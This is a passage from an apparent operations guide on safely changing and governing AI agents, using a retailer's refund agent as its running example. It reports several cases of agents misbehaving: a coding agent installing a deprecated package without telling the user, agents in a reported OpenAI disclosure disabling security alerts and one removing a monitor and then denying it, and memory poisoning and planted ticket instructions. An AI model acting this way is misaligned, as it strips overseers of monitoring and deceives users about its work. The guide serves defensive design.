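To freeze a local tool properly, the retailer has to record the exact version and hash of every dependency, or build the server once and run that stored copy everywhere. But frozen code gets no security fixes, so each frozen version needs a review date. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes four serious vulnerabilities that researchers at Glow Labs found in outdated servers. The maintainers archived the worst affected server in May 2025 and don't plan to fix it. The outdated packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

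A component inventory, which lists every package the agent relies on, should reveal such servers. But ordinary inventory software missed these because coding agents installed them while working, without adding them to a dependency file or registering an application. In 98% of the sessions Glow Labs reviewed, the agent apparently took the package's name from its model's training data. One agent looked the package up, saw a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Glow Labs reviewed only sessions in which an outdated server came up, so its figures don't show how common the problem is.

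The refund agent doesn't need to install anything, so the retailer can block installation and build its inventory from what the harness loads. An operator whose coding agent installs packages should repeat the inventory after changing the model, because the new model may generate different package names.

### Registries, signatures and a harmful update

Anyone can publish a server in MCP's public registry, so a listing there is weak evidence of safety. Commercial marketplaces can also carry malicious tools. Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that an attacker published a malicious extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations keep their own trusted registry of third-party components, allow only approved tools and versions, and recheck them regularly.

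The email company Postmark describes a harmful update to postmark-mcp, a package published by someone impersonating the company. The impersonator built up trust over 15 versions, then released version 1.0.16, which secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms that the package turned malicious in that version. Koi, the security company that found the change, reported 1,500 downloads a week and said the copied material included password resets, invoices and confidential documents. Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

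Several of the retailer's controls would probably have missed this. The policy decision point would have approved the email, because the agent asked to write only to the customer and the tool added the extra recipient afterwards. Pinning the tool to version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmful code out only until the retailer upgraded. Someone needs to compare the code of the two versions before the retailer upgrades. The retailer can also compare the recipients in its email provider's log with those the agent requested.

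A signature or attestation links a release to its publisher's key or build system, so it can expose a release by an outsider. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that someone used a compromised publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding assistant. That version installed another AI agent on users' machines and was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, advised package users to watch for attestations that suddenly disappear. That check wouldn't have helped with postmark-mcp, because its own publisher added the harmful code.

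Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have avoided the Cline version, but it would also delay security fixes. The retailer could skip the wait for releases that fix a known vulnerability and install them after a quicker review.

### What a hash misses in a hosted tool

The retailer can't pin a hosted tool to a fixed version, but it can record the server address, tool descriptions and schemas (which define the inputs or outputs a tool permits) that it approved. Whenever the agent connects, the harness compares the current hashes of these with the approved ones. If any differ, it blocks the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side. Hashing each tool separately prevents false alarms when only the order of the list changes.

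Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often such changes happen across all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifier. These included 370 servers, 4.2% of the 8,900, that had moved to a different host. MCP provides no way to notify existing users of such a move, and Kraishan recommends asking them for consent again when the host changes.

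Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine. A code scan of 14,353 servers found no obvious cases of instructions planted in tool descriptions, although it could have missed disguised ones. Reviewers have to pick out a rare harmful change from many harmless ones. Among servers that changed at all, the median gap between changed versions was one day, so reviewers at a retailer with several such tools could soon be approving changes without reading them.

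*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of registry text, found that rechecking only the tools that have changed before leaves too many descriptions unchecked. It recommends tying approval to the exact content and periodically checking the tools that have not changed before.

A matching hash shows only that the description and schemas are the same. The company changed the connector's meaning of "lost" only in the code, so every hash would still match. To detect that kind of change, the retailer has to test the tool's behaviour.

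Chen and colleagues developed a method for detecting changes in a tool's responses. When an operator approves a tool, the method records its responses to many test inputs. Later it resends a random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the old. The researchers replayed recorded calls to 59 tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks, and seven tools changed their responses even though their versions were pinned. Three were weather tools that returned legitimate new content, three returned new error messages, and one was a documentation recommender whose answers gradually changed completely. None of the changes appeared malicious.

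The retailer could test its connector with parcels delivered long ago, whose records should no longer change. If the connector now gives a wrong answer for a share *p* of parcels, the chance that *m* randomly chosen parcels reveal it is:

```
chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^m

p = 5%, m = 10:   1 − 0.95^10 = 40%
p = 5%, m = 60:   1 − 0.95^60 = 95%
```

The retailer should keep the selection of test parcels secret and change it each time, because a malicious tool could answer a fixed set correctly. It should also deliberately include unusual cases, because old parcels can reveal the new meaning of "lost" only if some of them once went ten days without a scan.

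Chen and colleagues tested an agent after replacing tools with altered versions that kept the same descriptions. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of 16 tasks without the checks and in 9 of 16 with them. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the changed behaviour. The agent appeared to complete every task in both cases, so a retailer that measured only completed tickets would not have noticed the errors.

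*MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to MCP systems, including changes to a tool's description, address, code and dependencies, as well as gradual drift. The table matches such changes with checks the retailer can run from outside.

| Change to a hosted tool | Check that can reveal it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| New description or schema | Compare hashes | A change between two checks |
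| New host | Compare the address with the approved one | A new owner at the old address |
| New code that gives different answers | Repeat test calls | Differences on inputs nobody tested |
| New code that copies data elsewhere but gives the same answers | None of these | Everything the agent sends to the tool |
| Many small changes over months | Compare with the first approved record | Changes too small for the test to detect |

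The only reliable protection against data copying is to send less data. The connector receives only tracking numbers, so a malicious version could learn little about customers. Test calls also suit only tools that read data. Testing the refund tool this way would pay out real refunds, so the retailer needs the payments company's test environment.

### What the Model Context Protocol provides

MCP versions the protocol but not individual tools. The current revision is dated July 28, 2026, and every request must include the protocol version it uses. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a tool by its name, description and input schema, with an optional title, icons, output schema and notes on behaviour. The definition has no version field, so an agent can't request an earlier version of a tool. Clients (the programs that connect to servers) must treat the notes on behaviour as untrusted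 unless they come from a trusted server.

A server that supports change notices can tell clients when its list of tools changes. Under the July revision, a client has to open a subscription to receive these notices, and even then the specification only recommends that the server send them. A notice contains no details of the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the previous one. This process doesn't detect changes to a tool's code if its definition stays the same.

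Tool lists now also include a lifetime, which is how long a client can reuse a stored copy. The specification's example is five minutes (300,000 milliseconds). A retailer that relied on stored copies could work from an old description for a few minutes after a change. It should also compute its hashes from the tool list retrieved with the live agent's credential, because a server may show different tools to callers with different permissions.

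The changelog for the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The policy covers only features of the core specification, so the company that hosts the shipping connector can still withdraw it without notice.

A proposal to pin tools by hash was still open on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design document for software that checks MCP traffic. The July list of changes doesn't include the proposal. For now, operators have to store and compare the hashes themselves or buy a gateway that does.

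### Tasks that span two versions

A refund may wait days for a courier's investigation or a staff decision, and the retailer may update the agent in the meantime. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) shows how such an update can corrupt a decision without causing an error. Its example is a fraud detection agent with a tool that scores transactions from 0 to 10. The times below are invented.

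| Time | Event | Description the model sees | Score it sees | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The old tool scores a transaction | 0 to 10 | 8 | Highly suspicious |
| 14:01 | The operator deploys a tool that scores from 0 to 100 | | | |
| 14:02 | The agent resumes with its saved history | 0 to 100 | 8 | Nearly clean |

The score of 8 now means 8% of the scale instead of 80%, so the agent lets the transaction through, although nobody has reassessed it. An automatic check of the tool's output wouldn't catch the error, because 8 is a valid score on both scales. The error occurs because the system stores the result in the task's history but takes the explanation of the result from the current code.

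Van Dongen and Guardiani propose two rules. An operator should deploy each version as a complete, unchanging snapshot of the code, prompts, tool definitions and model settings. Every task should finish on the version it started with, while new tasks go to the latest one. Under these rules, the resumed agent would still see "0 to 10" next to the 8 at 14:02 and treat the transaction as suspicious.

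The authors work on Restate, software that implements these rules, but the argument doesn't depend on their product. The main limitation for the retailer is that a snapshot can't preserve a hosted tool or model that the provider has withdrawn. The retailer can reduce the risk by having its tools return "8 on a scale of 0 to 10" instead of just 8, so that the history records what the number means.

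The snapshots also include guardrails, which seems too broad. If the retailer cuts the refund cap from $50 to $20 on Tuesday, a task that started on Monday shouldn't keep the old cap. The gateway should apply tighter limits and permission revocations to every task immediately. Looser limits can apply only to new tasks.

An urgent security fix should override the rule that a task stays on its original version. Suppose the retailer discovers that its email tool copies messages to a stranger while 60 tasks are waiting to use it. Letting those tasks finish normally would leak 60 more emails. Van Dongen and Guardiani allow operators to move or restart running tasks as a deliberate, recorded step. The retailer could do so as follows:

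1. Revoke the old tool's credential so that no task can use it.
2. List the waiting tasks and what each has already done.
3. Restart each task from its original ticket on the fixed version, without the old history.
4. Give the new task a verified record of any refund already paid, so that it doesn't pay again.

Moving a task with its full history is faster, but it risks the same misreading as the 8. This method is reasonable only if the fix leaves every description, instruction and unit of measurement unchanged. A minor improvement doesn't justify either method, because the old version can safely finish its work.

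### Instructions as code

The retailer should version its instructions like code and record the author, reason and reviewer for each edit. It should also save the full text sent to the model, because the harness may add its own instructions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) analysed 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that developers' revisions to the text sent to the model extended well beyond the main system prompt, often with no recorded reason. The study didn't measure how those edits affected the agents' work.

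Adding one sentence of guidance can greatly change an agent's behavior. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents on 40 projects whose instruction files conflicted with the existing code. The extra sentence raised the share of the agents' choices that matched the code from about 4% to 91.4% (658 of 720). Claude Code went from 7.5% to 94.4%, and OpenAI's Codex CLI from 0.8% to 88.3%.

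Without the sentence, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the projects' original tests failed after 17 of them. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, so the same stale instruction did much more harm with Codex CLI.

Sensible-sounding instructions can also make an agent worse. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) told a coding agent to follow a test-driven procedure without identifying the relevant tests. Its regression rate was 9.94%, higher than with no intervention. In a separate setup with another model, giving the agent a map of which tests covered which code raised the share of issues it resolved from 24% to 32%. The refund agent's equivalent might be a table of each courier's claim deadlines, which would probably help more than an instruction to "check deadlines carefully".

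All three studies concern programming, where conflicts are easy to create and count. Their percentages won't apply to refunds, but instructions that still give the old 30-day returns period are out of date in the same way as the stale file.

To test for conflicts, the retailer can write tickets in which two rules require different actions. If the instructions already include "refund lost parcels" and someone adds "send customers with more than three claims this year to staff", the test ticket should come from a customer making a fourth claim this year, for a parcel that really is lost. The retailer also has to state which rule takes priority, because otherwise nobody can mark the agent's answer right or wrong.

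Thirty rules form 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2), but adding a 31st creates only 30 more, and a reviewer can dismiss most of those at a glance. The reviewer should also compare the new rule with the tool descriptions and the gateway's limits. If the instructions allow automatic refunds up to $60 while the gateway holds anything above $50, no forbidden payment will go through, but the agent may tell customers that their money is on its way when it is being held.

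A general priority rule, such as "where these instructions and the order system differ, follow the order system", needs testing both with outdated instructions and with errors in the order system. The rule will override outdated instructions, but it will also make the agent follow the order system's errors. Asking the agent to report each conflict helps staff find out which source is wrong. In the stale-file experiment, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs with the added sentence.

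### Memory changes without a release

When a refund agent saves a note to memory, the note can affect the next ticket as much as an edited instruction would, even though nobody has deployed a new version. A person reviews an edited instruction before it takes effect, but the agent may save hundreds of unreviewed notes a day, based on material from customers. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that memory adds to the text an attacker can exploit, and recommends that agents take account of how trustworthy each source is.

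They can do this only if each note has a record of its provenance, meaning where it came from. The retailer's notes might look like this:

```
note 201   source: customer's ticket       based on: none
           "Courier X marked my parcel delivered, but nobody came"

note 214   source: agent's own summary     based on: 201, 207
           "Courier X's delivery records are unreliable"

note 230   source: agent's own summary     based on: 214
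           "For Courier X, refund without checking delivery records"
```

If the customer was lying in note 201, a single false claim has become a general policy in two steps. Note 230 also breaks the baseline's rule that no note may change an instruction, though a filter could miss it because the agent phrased it as a lesson from experience. A summary should never have a higher trust rating than its least trustworthy source. By that rule, notes 214 and 230 would both still count as customer claims.

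Expiry dates limit how long a false note can do harm, but summaries can extend that time. The baseline deletes notes after 90 days. If the agent repeats a false claim in a summary on day 89, the summary gets a new number and its own 90-day limit, so the claim lasts until day 179. Each summary should expire when its earliest source does. If the information is worth keeping longer, a staff member can check it and save it as a new note with its own evidence.

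Staff can't read every note, so they should start with those that could affect the most tickets. A simple design would let the agent use a note only on tickets from the customer it concerns. More general notes, such as one about a courier, would go through the same review as changes to the instructions. The agent would learn more slowly, but one customer's lie couldn't affect other customers' refunds.

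Removing a false note is hard once the agent has based other notes on it. Deleting note 201 leaves 214 and 230 in place. If every note leads to two more, five rounds of summaries produce 62 descendants (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). The "based on" field lets the retailer find them, but they are not all necessarily false. Note 214 also relies on note 207, which may be true, so the retailer should delete 214 and have the agent write a new summary from the remaining evidence. Without provenance records, staff would have to search for similar wording and could easily miss a note that never mentions the original claim.

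A cruder remedy is for the retailer to restore a snapshot, a dated copy of the whole memory, from the day before note 201 was saved. If the agent has saved 40 notes a day for the 30 days since then, this discards 1,200 notes, most of them probably accurate. The retailer can add the unaffected notes back, but it needs provenance records to identify them.

Snapshots also help find past harm. If the retailer records which snapshot each ticket used, it can rerun the affected tickets in a test environment, with and without the false notes, and see which decisions change. It should run each ticket several times, as when comparing models.

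A false note may also have spread beyond the agent's memory. The agent could have written "courier unreliable" in an order record, and after the clean-up it might read that record and save the claim again as if it came from an independent source. The retailer has to search every system the agent can write to, and mark the agent's text so the agent can't later use it as evidence for its own conclusions. The retailer also has to deal separately with payments already made and emails already sent.

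## Changing permissions, autonomy and the controls themselves

An agent's permissions determine what it can reach, and its autonomy is how much it does without asking. Giving the refund agent access to purchase histories widens its permissions, while letting it pay $80 refunds without a staff decision increases its autonomy. An operator can often increase one by reducing the other. Anthropic told NIST that a tighter perimeter lets an agent operate more freely inside it, whereas a more open environment depends more on approvals.

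### How access accumulates

Scope creep is the gradual growth of an agent's access beyond what its task needs. It usually starts with a reasonable decision. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, written by a co-founder of the access management company JumpCloud, describes how this typically happens. A team tries out an agent with an existing account or key. The pilot goes into production with the original token still active, the agent gets broader permissions for new tasks, and eventually nobody is sure who owns the agent.

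The refund agent could follow that route in less than a year:

| Month | Event | Access added | Still needed in December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A developer starts a pilot with their own token | Read every order | No, one order per ticket is enough |
| April | The pilot goes live with the same token | None | The token should have gone |
| June | The fraud team starts a three-month trial | Read purchase histories | No, the trial ended in August |
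| September | Staff ask the agent to correct addresses | Change delivery addresses | Yes |
| November | The developer moves to another team | None | Nobody now owns the agent |

Each request was small compared with the access the agent already had, and nobody approved the combination. By December, an instruction planted in a ticket could get the agent to search for expensive orders that hadn't shipped and redirect them to a new address. The ability to change addresses would be much less useful to a thief who couldn't search for orders worth stealing.

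Companies have long had procedures for employees who join, change jobs or leave. These don't work well for agents, which may inherit their creator's permissions and stay active after the creator moves on. In JumpCloud's survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and US, 83% said that non-human identities outnumbered employees at their organisation, but only 21% had controls to govern them. JumpCloud sells such controls. Non-human identities also include ordinary software accounts, so the survey is better evidence of an old backlog of ungoverned accounts than of a new problem with agents.

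### Owners, expiry dates and reviews

The retailer can attach an owner, a purpose and an end date to every permission:

```
permission    read purchase histories
purpose       fraud-check trial
owner         fraud team lead
granted       2 June
expires       31 August
last used     28 August
on expiry     agent sends doubtful claims to staff
```

The owner should be a named person who can explain why the agent needs the access. If that person changes jobs, the personnel system should notify their manager, who either takes over the permission or lets it end.

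The expiry date is separate from the lifetime of the agent's tokens. A token to read an order might last only five minutes, but the agent can keep requesting new ones until somebody withdraws its right to do so, so an agent with very short-lived tokens can still have years of accumulated access. The record also needs to include what happens on expiry, because a refund permission that ends without warning on December 24 would cause trouble. A reminder a month earlier gives the owner time to renew it.

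Logs can show which permissions the agent no longer uses. If it hasn't opened a purchase history in 90 days, the retailer can remove that access and see whether anyone objects. Some permissions are rarely used but important, such as the right to cancel a mistaken refund, so the owner should be able to exempt them from removal. The agent may also use access often without needing it. For example, it may read the customer's full history on every ticket simply because the tool is there. The retailer can test whether the agent's decisions get worse without that access.

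Periodic review catches what the other methods miss, including combinations of permissions. ITPro recommends tying reviews to each agent's risk. The retailer might review permissions to move money every quarter and read-only access once a year. The reviewer should ask whether the retailer would grant the same set of permissions today. Reviewers are more likely to approve permissions without thinking if they are given a list of 40 with a checkbox beside each.

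### Graduated autonomy

Under graduated autonomy, an operator lets an agent do more on its own in stages. Podala Narasimha sets out one scheme for agents that run computer systems. It sorts tools by what they can do and by where the agent uses them: development, where programmers build software; staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system; or production, the live system.

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
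|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading a log | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as drafting a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act, such as restarting a program | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a program | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

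Podala Narasimha recommends offering a "propose" version of every tool that takes an action. For the refund agent, this version would draft a refund for staff to send. The agent can still do almost all of the work, and the retailer collects a record of what the agent would have done on its own.

Automatic refunds of up to $50 already go beyond what the table allows, since it requires approval for any action in production. That is defensible because the payments credential limits the amount and the destination. Podala Narasimha also expects operators to start by letting agents observe and propose in production, then widen autonomy for one class of action at a time as evidence accumulates. The paper doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or report measurements of how agents perform in each tier.

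### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has put numbers on similar stages. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions that an AI system writes without a doctor's visit. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the system can choose from eight topical medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the stages:

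1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To leave that stage, a company must show at least 95% agreement between the system and the physicians and no missed "hard stops", which are rules excluding patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. The office says this evidence must cover "hundreds of cases", which doesn't clearly match HealthDay's figure of 100 patients. A company that misses a benchmark stays in its current stage, however long it has been running.

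The authority also expires, because an agreement lasts at most 12 months. The state can grant up to two 12-month extensions, each requiring a new decision.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why the state counts evidence separately for different tasks. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. It was originally due to gain autonomy after 250 renewals in total, but the state changed the rule to 250 for each group of medications. Under the old rule, the system could have gained autonomy over a drug it had hardly ever handled after hundreds of routine renewals of other drugs. The state also removed two drugs from the pilot after the Medical Licensing Board warned of risks to residents and complained that nobody had consulted it.

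In Doctronic's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state had started an independent review. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians agree with each other. Nolla's two independent reviewers could provide that comparison, and the retailer could get one by having two employees judge the same claims.

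John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own and doubts they can meet the standards required of physicians. Nolla's chief executive replies that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Both can be right, since a system may be safe enough to handle acne creams but far from safe enough to handle heart drugs. Nolla's pilot is too recent to show whether lighter review works.

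A monthly check of 10% of prescriptions will miss some errors. If the system wrote 500 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have only a 41% chance of including any of the five. Utah partly compensates by requiring physicians to review every reported adverse event.

### How much evidence a wider limit needs

Suppose the refund agent handles 300 claims without a wrongful payment. Its failure rate may not be zero, because an agent that fails rarely can easily get through 300 claims without a mistake. If each claim independently has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

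```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3 / n

n = 100      p ≈ 3%
n = 300      p ≈ 1%
n = 3,000    p ≈ 0.1%
```

One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the retailer would then need about 475 claims in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. It can't restart the count after each failure, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of no failures in any batch of 300. Over 14 batches, it would be more likely than not to pass at least one.

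The calculation also shows how strict Utah's tests are. If a system agrees with physicians in exactly 95 of 100 cases, its true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Whether a system catches hard stops can be tested only on patients who should trigger one. If the first 100 patients included 20 such patients, a system that caught all 20 could still miss up to 14% in the long run. Utah requires fixed rules for these exclusions, which helps because a tester can check an age limit directly. But the severity limit depends on a score the system works out from a photograph.

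Now suppose the retailer wants to raise the automatic limit from $50 to $500. At a 1% failure rate, wrongful payments under the old limit cost at most $0.50 per refund on average (1% × $50). Keeping that maximum at $0.50 under the new limit requires a failure rate of 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 clean cases to establish.

Those cases can't be $50 refunds, because larger claims raise different problems. A $38 claim is usually about one lost parcel, while a $480 claim may involve a damaged appliance, a partial return or a dispute over what was in the box. Larger payments also attract people who wouldn't bother to cheat for $38. The agent's record on small claims is weak evidence of how it handles these problems, just as Doctronic's record on one group of drugs is weak evidence of how it handles another.

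The retailer can collect relevant evidence by having the agent propose decisions on larger claims while staff decide the same claims without first seeing its proposals. Staff already handle about 30 claims a day above $50, so collecting 3,000 would take 100 days. But if only two a day are above $300, collecting 3,000 of those would take more than four years. The retailer would have to replace the model long before then, after which much of the evidence would no longer apply.

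A clean record may therefore never be long enough to justify full autonomy for rare and expensive actions. The retailer would also gain little from it, since two claims a day, at four minutes each, take staff only eight minutes. It makes more sense to raise the limit to $100 or $150, where evidence builds up quickly, and leave the largest claims to people.

All of these bounds assume independent cases. Suppose the 300 claims came in 30 clusters of ten, each cluster caused by one courier's lost van. The agent will probably get all ten claims in a cluster right or all ten wrong. A standard correction divides the number of cases by a factor that depends on the cluster size *m* and the correlation *ρ*, which runs from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones:

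```
effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
                = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)
                ≈ 55
```

With 55 effective cases, the upper bound is about 5% instead of 1%. This correction is rough when there are no failures from which to measure the correlation, so the retailer should also check how varied its cases were. For example, a test run in spring would miss problems specific to December, however many claims it included.

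The bound also depends on reviewers noticing the failures. If they recognise only half of the wrongful refunds, finding none in 300 cases supports an upper bound of 2%. They may never count a refund as wrongful if the customer successfully lied about a parcel.

### Automatic tightening and its cost

A monitor can reduce an agent's authority automatically, but a person should approve any increase. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. Podala Narasimha's circuit breaker halts an agent after failed repairs and can also do so after repeated refusals by the gateway. In Utah, a severe adverse event immediately returns a system to full human review, while moving to lighter review requires an application.

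The difference is justified because a monitor that wrongly lowers the refund cap makes some customers wait until staff can look at their claims, while software that wrongly raises it may lose the retailer money it can't recover. People could also manipulate an automatic increase. If the cap rose after every 300 clean refunds, someone planning a large fraud could first make small, honest claims from several accounts. Restoring authority after an alarm also needs approval, just as returning a revoked credential does.

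Automatic tightening can create extra work for staff, though, because some alarms are false. Suppose an hourly check on the refund agent raises a false alarm 0.5% of the time, and each alarm removes the agent's refund permission for half a day. The retailer pays about 50 automatic refunds a day, so staff would have to handle about 25 by hand after each false alarm.

- False alarms a year: 8,760 × 0.005 = about 44
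- Staff time: 44 × 25 refunds × 4 minutes = about 73 hours
- Cost at $30 an hour: about $2,200

If a real fault occurs once a year and the alarm stops it one day sooner, the alarm saves at most $2,000, the daily refund cap. The alarm would cost more than it saved, even before counting the 1,100 customers whose refunds it delayed. The same alarm would be well worth its cost for an agent that could lose $200,000 in a day.

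A milder response can keep most of the protection at a much lower cost. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends designing agents to keep some functions when others fail. The retailer could switch the agent from paying refunds to proposing them, or hold only refunds that match the suspicious pattern. If a fifth of refunds match, holding only those reduces the annual cost to about $440. Removing all access at once is still the right response to a stolen credential, because any further payment might go to a thief.

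Too many false alarms are also a risk, because somebody is likely to respond by raising the alarm's threshold or switching it off. That decision may get less scrutiny than a change to the agent would.

### Changing a safeguard

The retailer should treat a change to a filter, monitor or approval rule as a change to a safeguard, even if only one number changes. It needs to test both how much harm the changed control misses and how much legitimate work it blocks, because almost any filter can reduce one by increasing the other.

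Suppose the ticket filter flags anything that scores above 0.80 and sends it to staff. The support manager proposes raising the threshold to 0.90 because staff spend too long on honest tickets. The retailer tries both settings on the same 200 tickets with planted instructions and 2,000 ordinary ones:

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions missed | 12 of 200 (6%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |
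| Ordinary tickets flagged | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) |
| Ordinary tickets flagged in a day of 1,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Staff time on those tickets, at 4 minutes each | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |

The change would save staff an hour a day. If one ticket a day contained an attack, the filter would also miss about 26 more attacks a year. Before deciding, the retailer should run the newly missed tickets through the remaining controls.

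The support manager benefits from the saved hour, so someone else, such as the security lead, should approve the change. Likewise, if the security lead wants a stricter filter, the support manager should review how many honest customers it would delay. In an emergency, a stricter control can take effect first and be reviewed afterwards.

Live results can be misleading after such a change. If alerts fall by half in the week after the retailer edits a monitor, the agent may be behaving better or the monitor may be detecting less. To find out which, the retailer can replay the same recorded cases through both versions of the monitor.

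A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, so staff can mistake the failure for a quiet day. The retailer can send the monitor a harmless test event every morning, such as a simulated refund to an unknown card, and alert staff through a separate channel if no alarm arrives within a few minutes.

The agent should have no write access to its own permissions, controls or logs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that operators bar agents from changing their own privileges, keep them in environments where they can't write to the logs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. It also recommends that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

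On some cloud platforms, a label in an agent's configuration files determines which cloud permissions the agent receives. Podala Narasimha warns that an agent able to edit those files could widen its access without changing anything in the permission system, and recommends that a separate platform team control the link between the label and the permissions.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

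In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as covering automatic alerts to the security team, and turned them off. The other removed a monitor while copying a program to match an existing version, then told the user it hadn't.

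Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, or too much determination to finish the task, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The company was developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

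The disclosure doesn't report how many coding jobs the agents completed without touching a monitor, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. The false denial makes a purely innocent explanation harder to accept, although models also make false statements about their work by mistake. Operators don't need to know whether an agent was overzealous or evasive before acting, because removing its ability to change the monitor can stop it in either case.

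Adding "never disable monitoring" to the instructions would be a weaker remedy. The agents misinterpreted the rules they already had, and they could misinterpret a new one too. OpenAI has also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, though training reduced the problem.

The refund agent can't edit code, but the retailer's programmers may use a coding agent to maintain the harness. If asked to tidy up the code, that agent could delete the lines that record each refund. The retailer can keep the monitoring code in a separate project that the coding agent can't modify, and require the security lead's approval for any change that affects the connection to the monitoring code. It can also set the refund agent to start only after the monitor confirms that it is receiving data.

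### Low-risk tasks or wider autonomy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They say that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

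The most plausible reading of this advice is that agents should act alone only where the risk is low and that people should decide the rest. Read literally, as limiting agents to low-risk work, it would rule out the refund agent, which reads customers' personal details and moves money. It would also make two of the same guidance's recommendations unnecessary, namely human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones. Whether a task is low-risk depends partly on the controls. Paying refunds from an unrestricted account is clearly risky, but limiting each refund to $50, paid to the original card and within a daily cap, makes it much less so.

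Anthropic argues for wider autonomy. It told NIST that if a person has to approve every action, much of the benefit disappears and they might as well do the task themselves. It also warned that overly restrictive approaches could hold back productivity and leave the US behind less cautious competitors. To support the benefits, it cited its own research reporting that staff had become two to three times more productive in a year. Anthropic sells agents, and its figure doesn't show how much of the gain depended on letting them act without approval. The agencies give no failure rates to support their limit.

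The two sides agree more on method than on how much autonomy agents should eventually have. The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases and evaluating them continuously to decide when to widen or reduce their access. Anthropic describes a similar approach with Claude in Chrome, an agent that uses a web browser. It released the product to about 1,000 subscribers, built safeguards based on what it learned from them, and then opened it to all paying users, still as a research preview.

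Businesses seem to be moving faster than either approach would recommend. In JumpCloud's survey, a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. ITPro doesn't say what replaced those reviews. Some organisations may be no less safe if they replaced them with hard limits on what the agent could do. But only 21% reported controls over their non-human identities, so many probably just removed the check.

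The agencies' advice is most persuasive for rare actions with permanent effects, because there may never be enough evidence to justify autonomy for them. Anthropic's argument is strongest for small, reversible actions, which produce evidence quickly and whose review would otherwise take up most of the time people spend on approvals.

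## Staged release, rollback and retirement

A change can pass its tests, get approval and still go wrong with real customers. Operators therefore release changes in stages and prepare for a *rollback*, which returns the agent to an earlier approved configuration. A rollback does not reverse payments the agent has already made.

### What each stage can reveal

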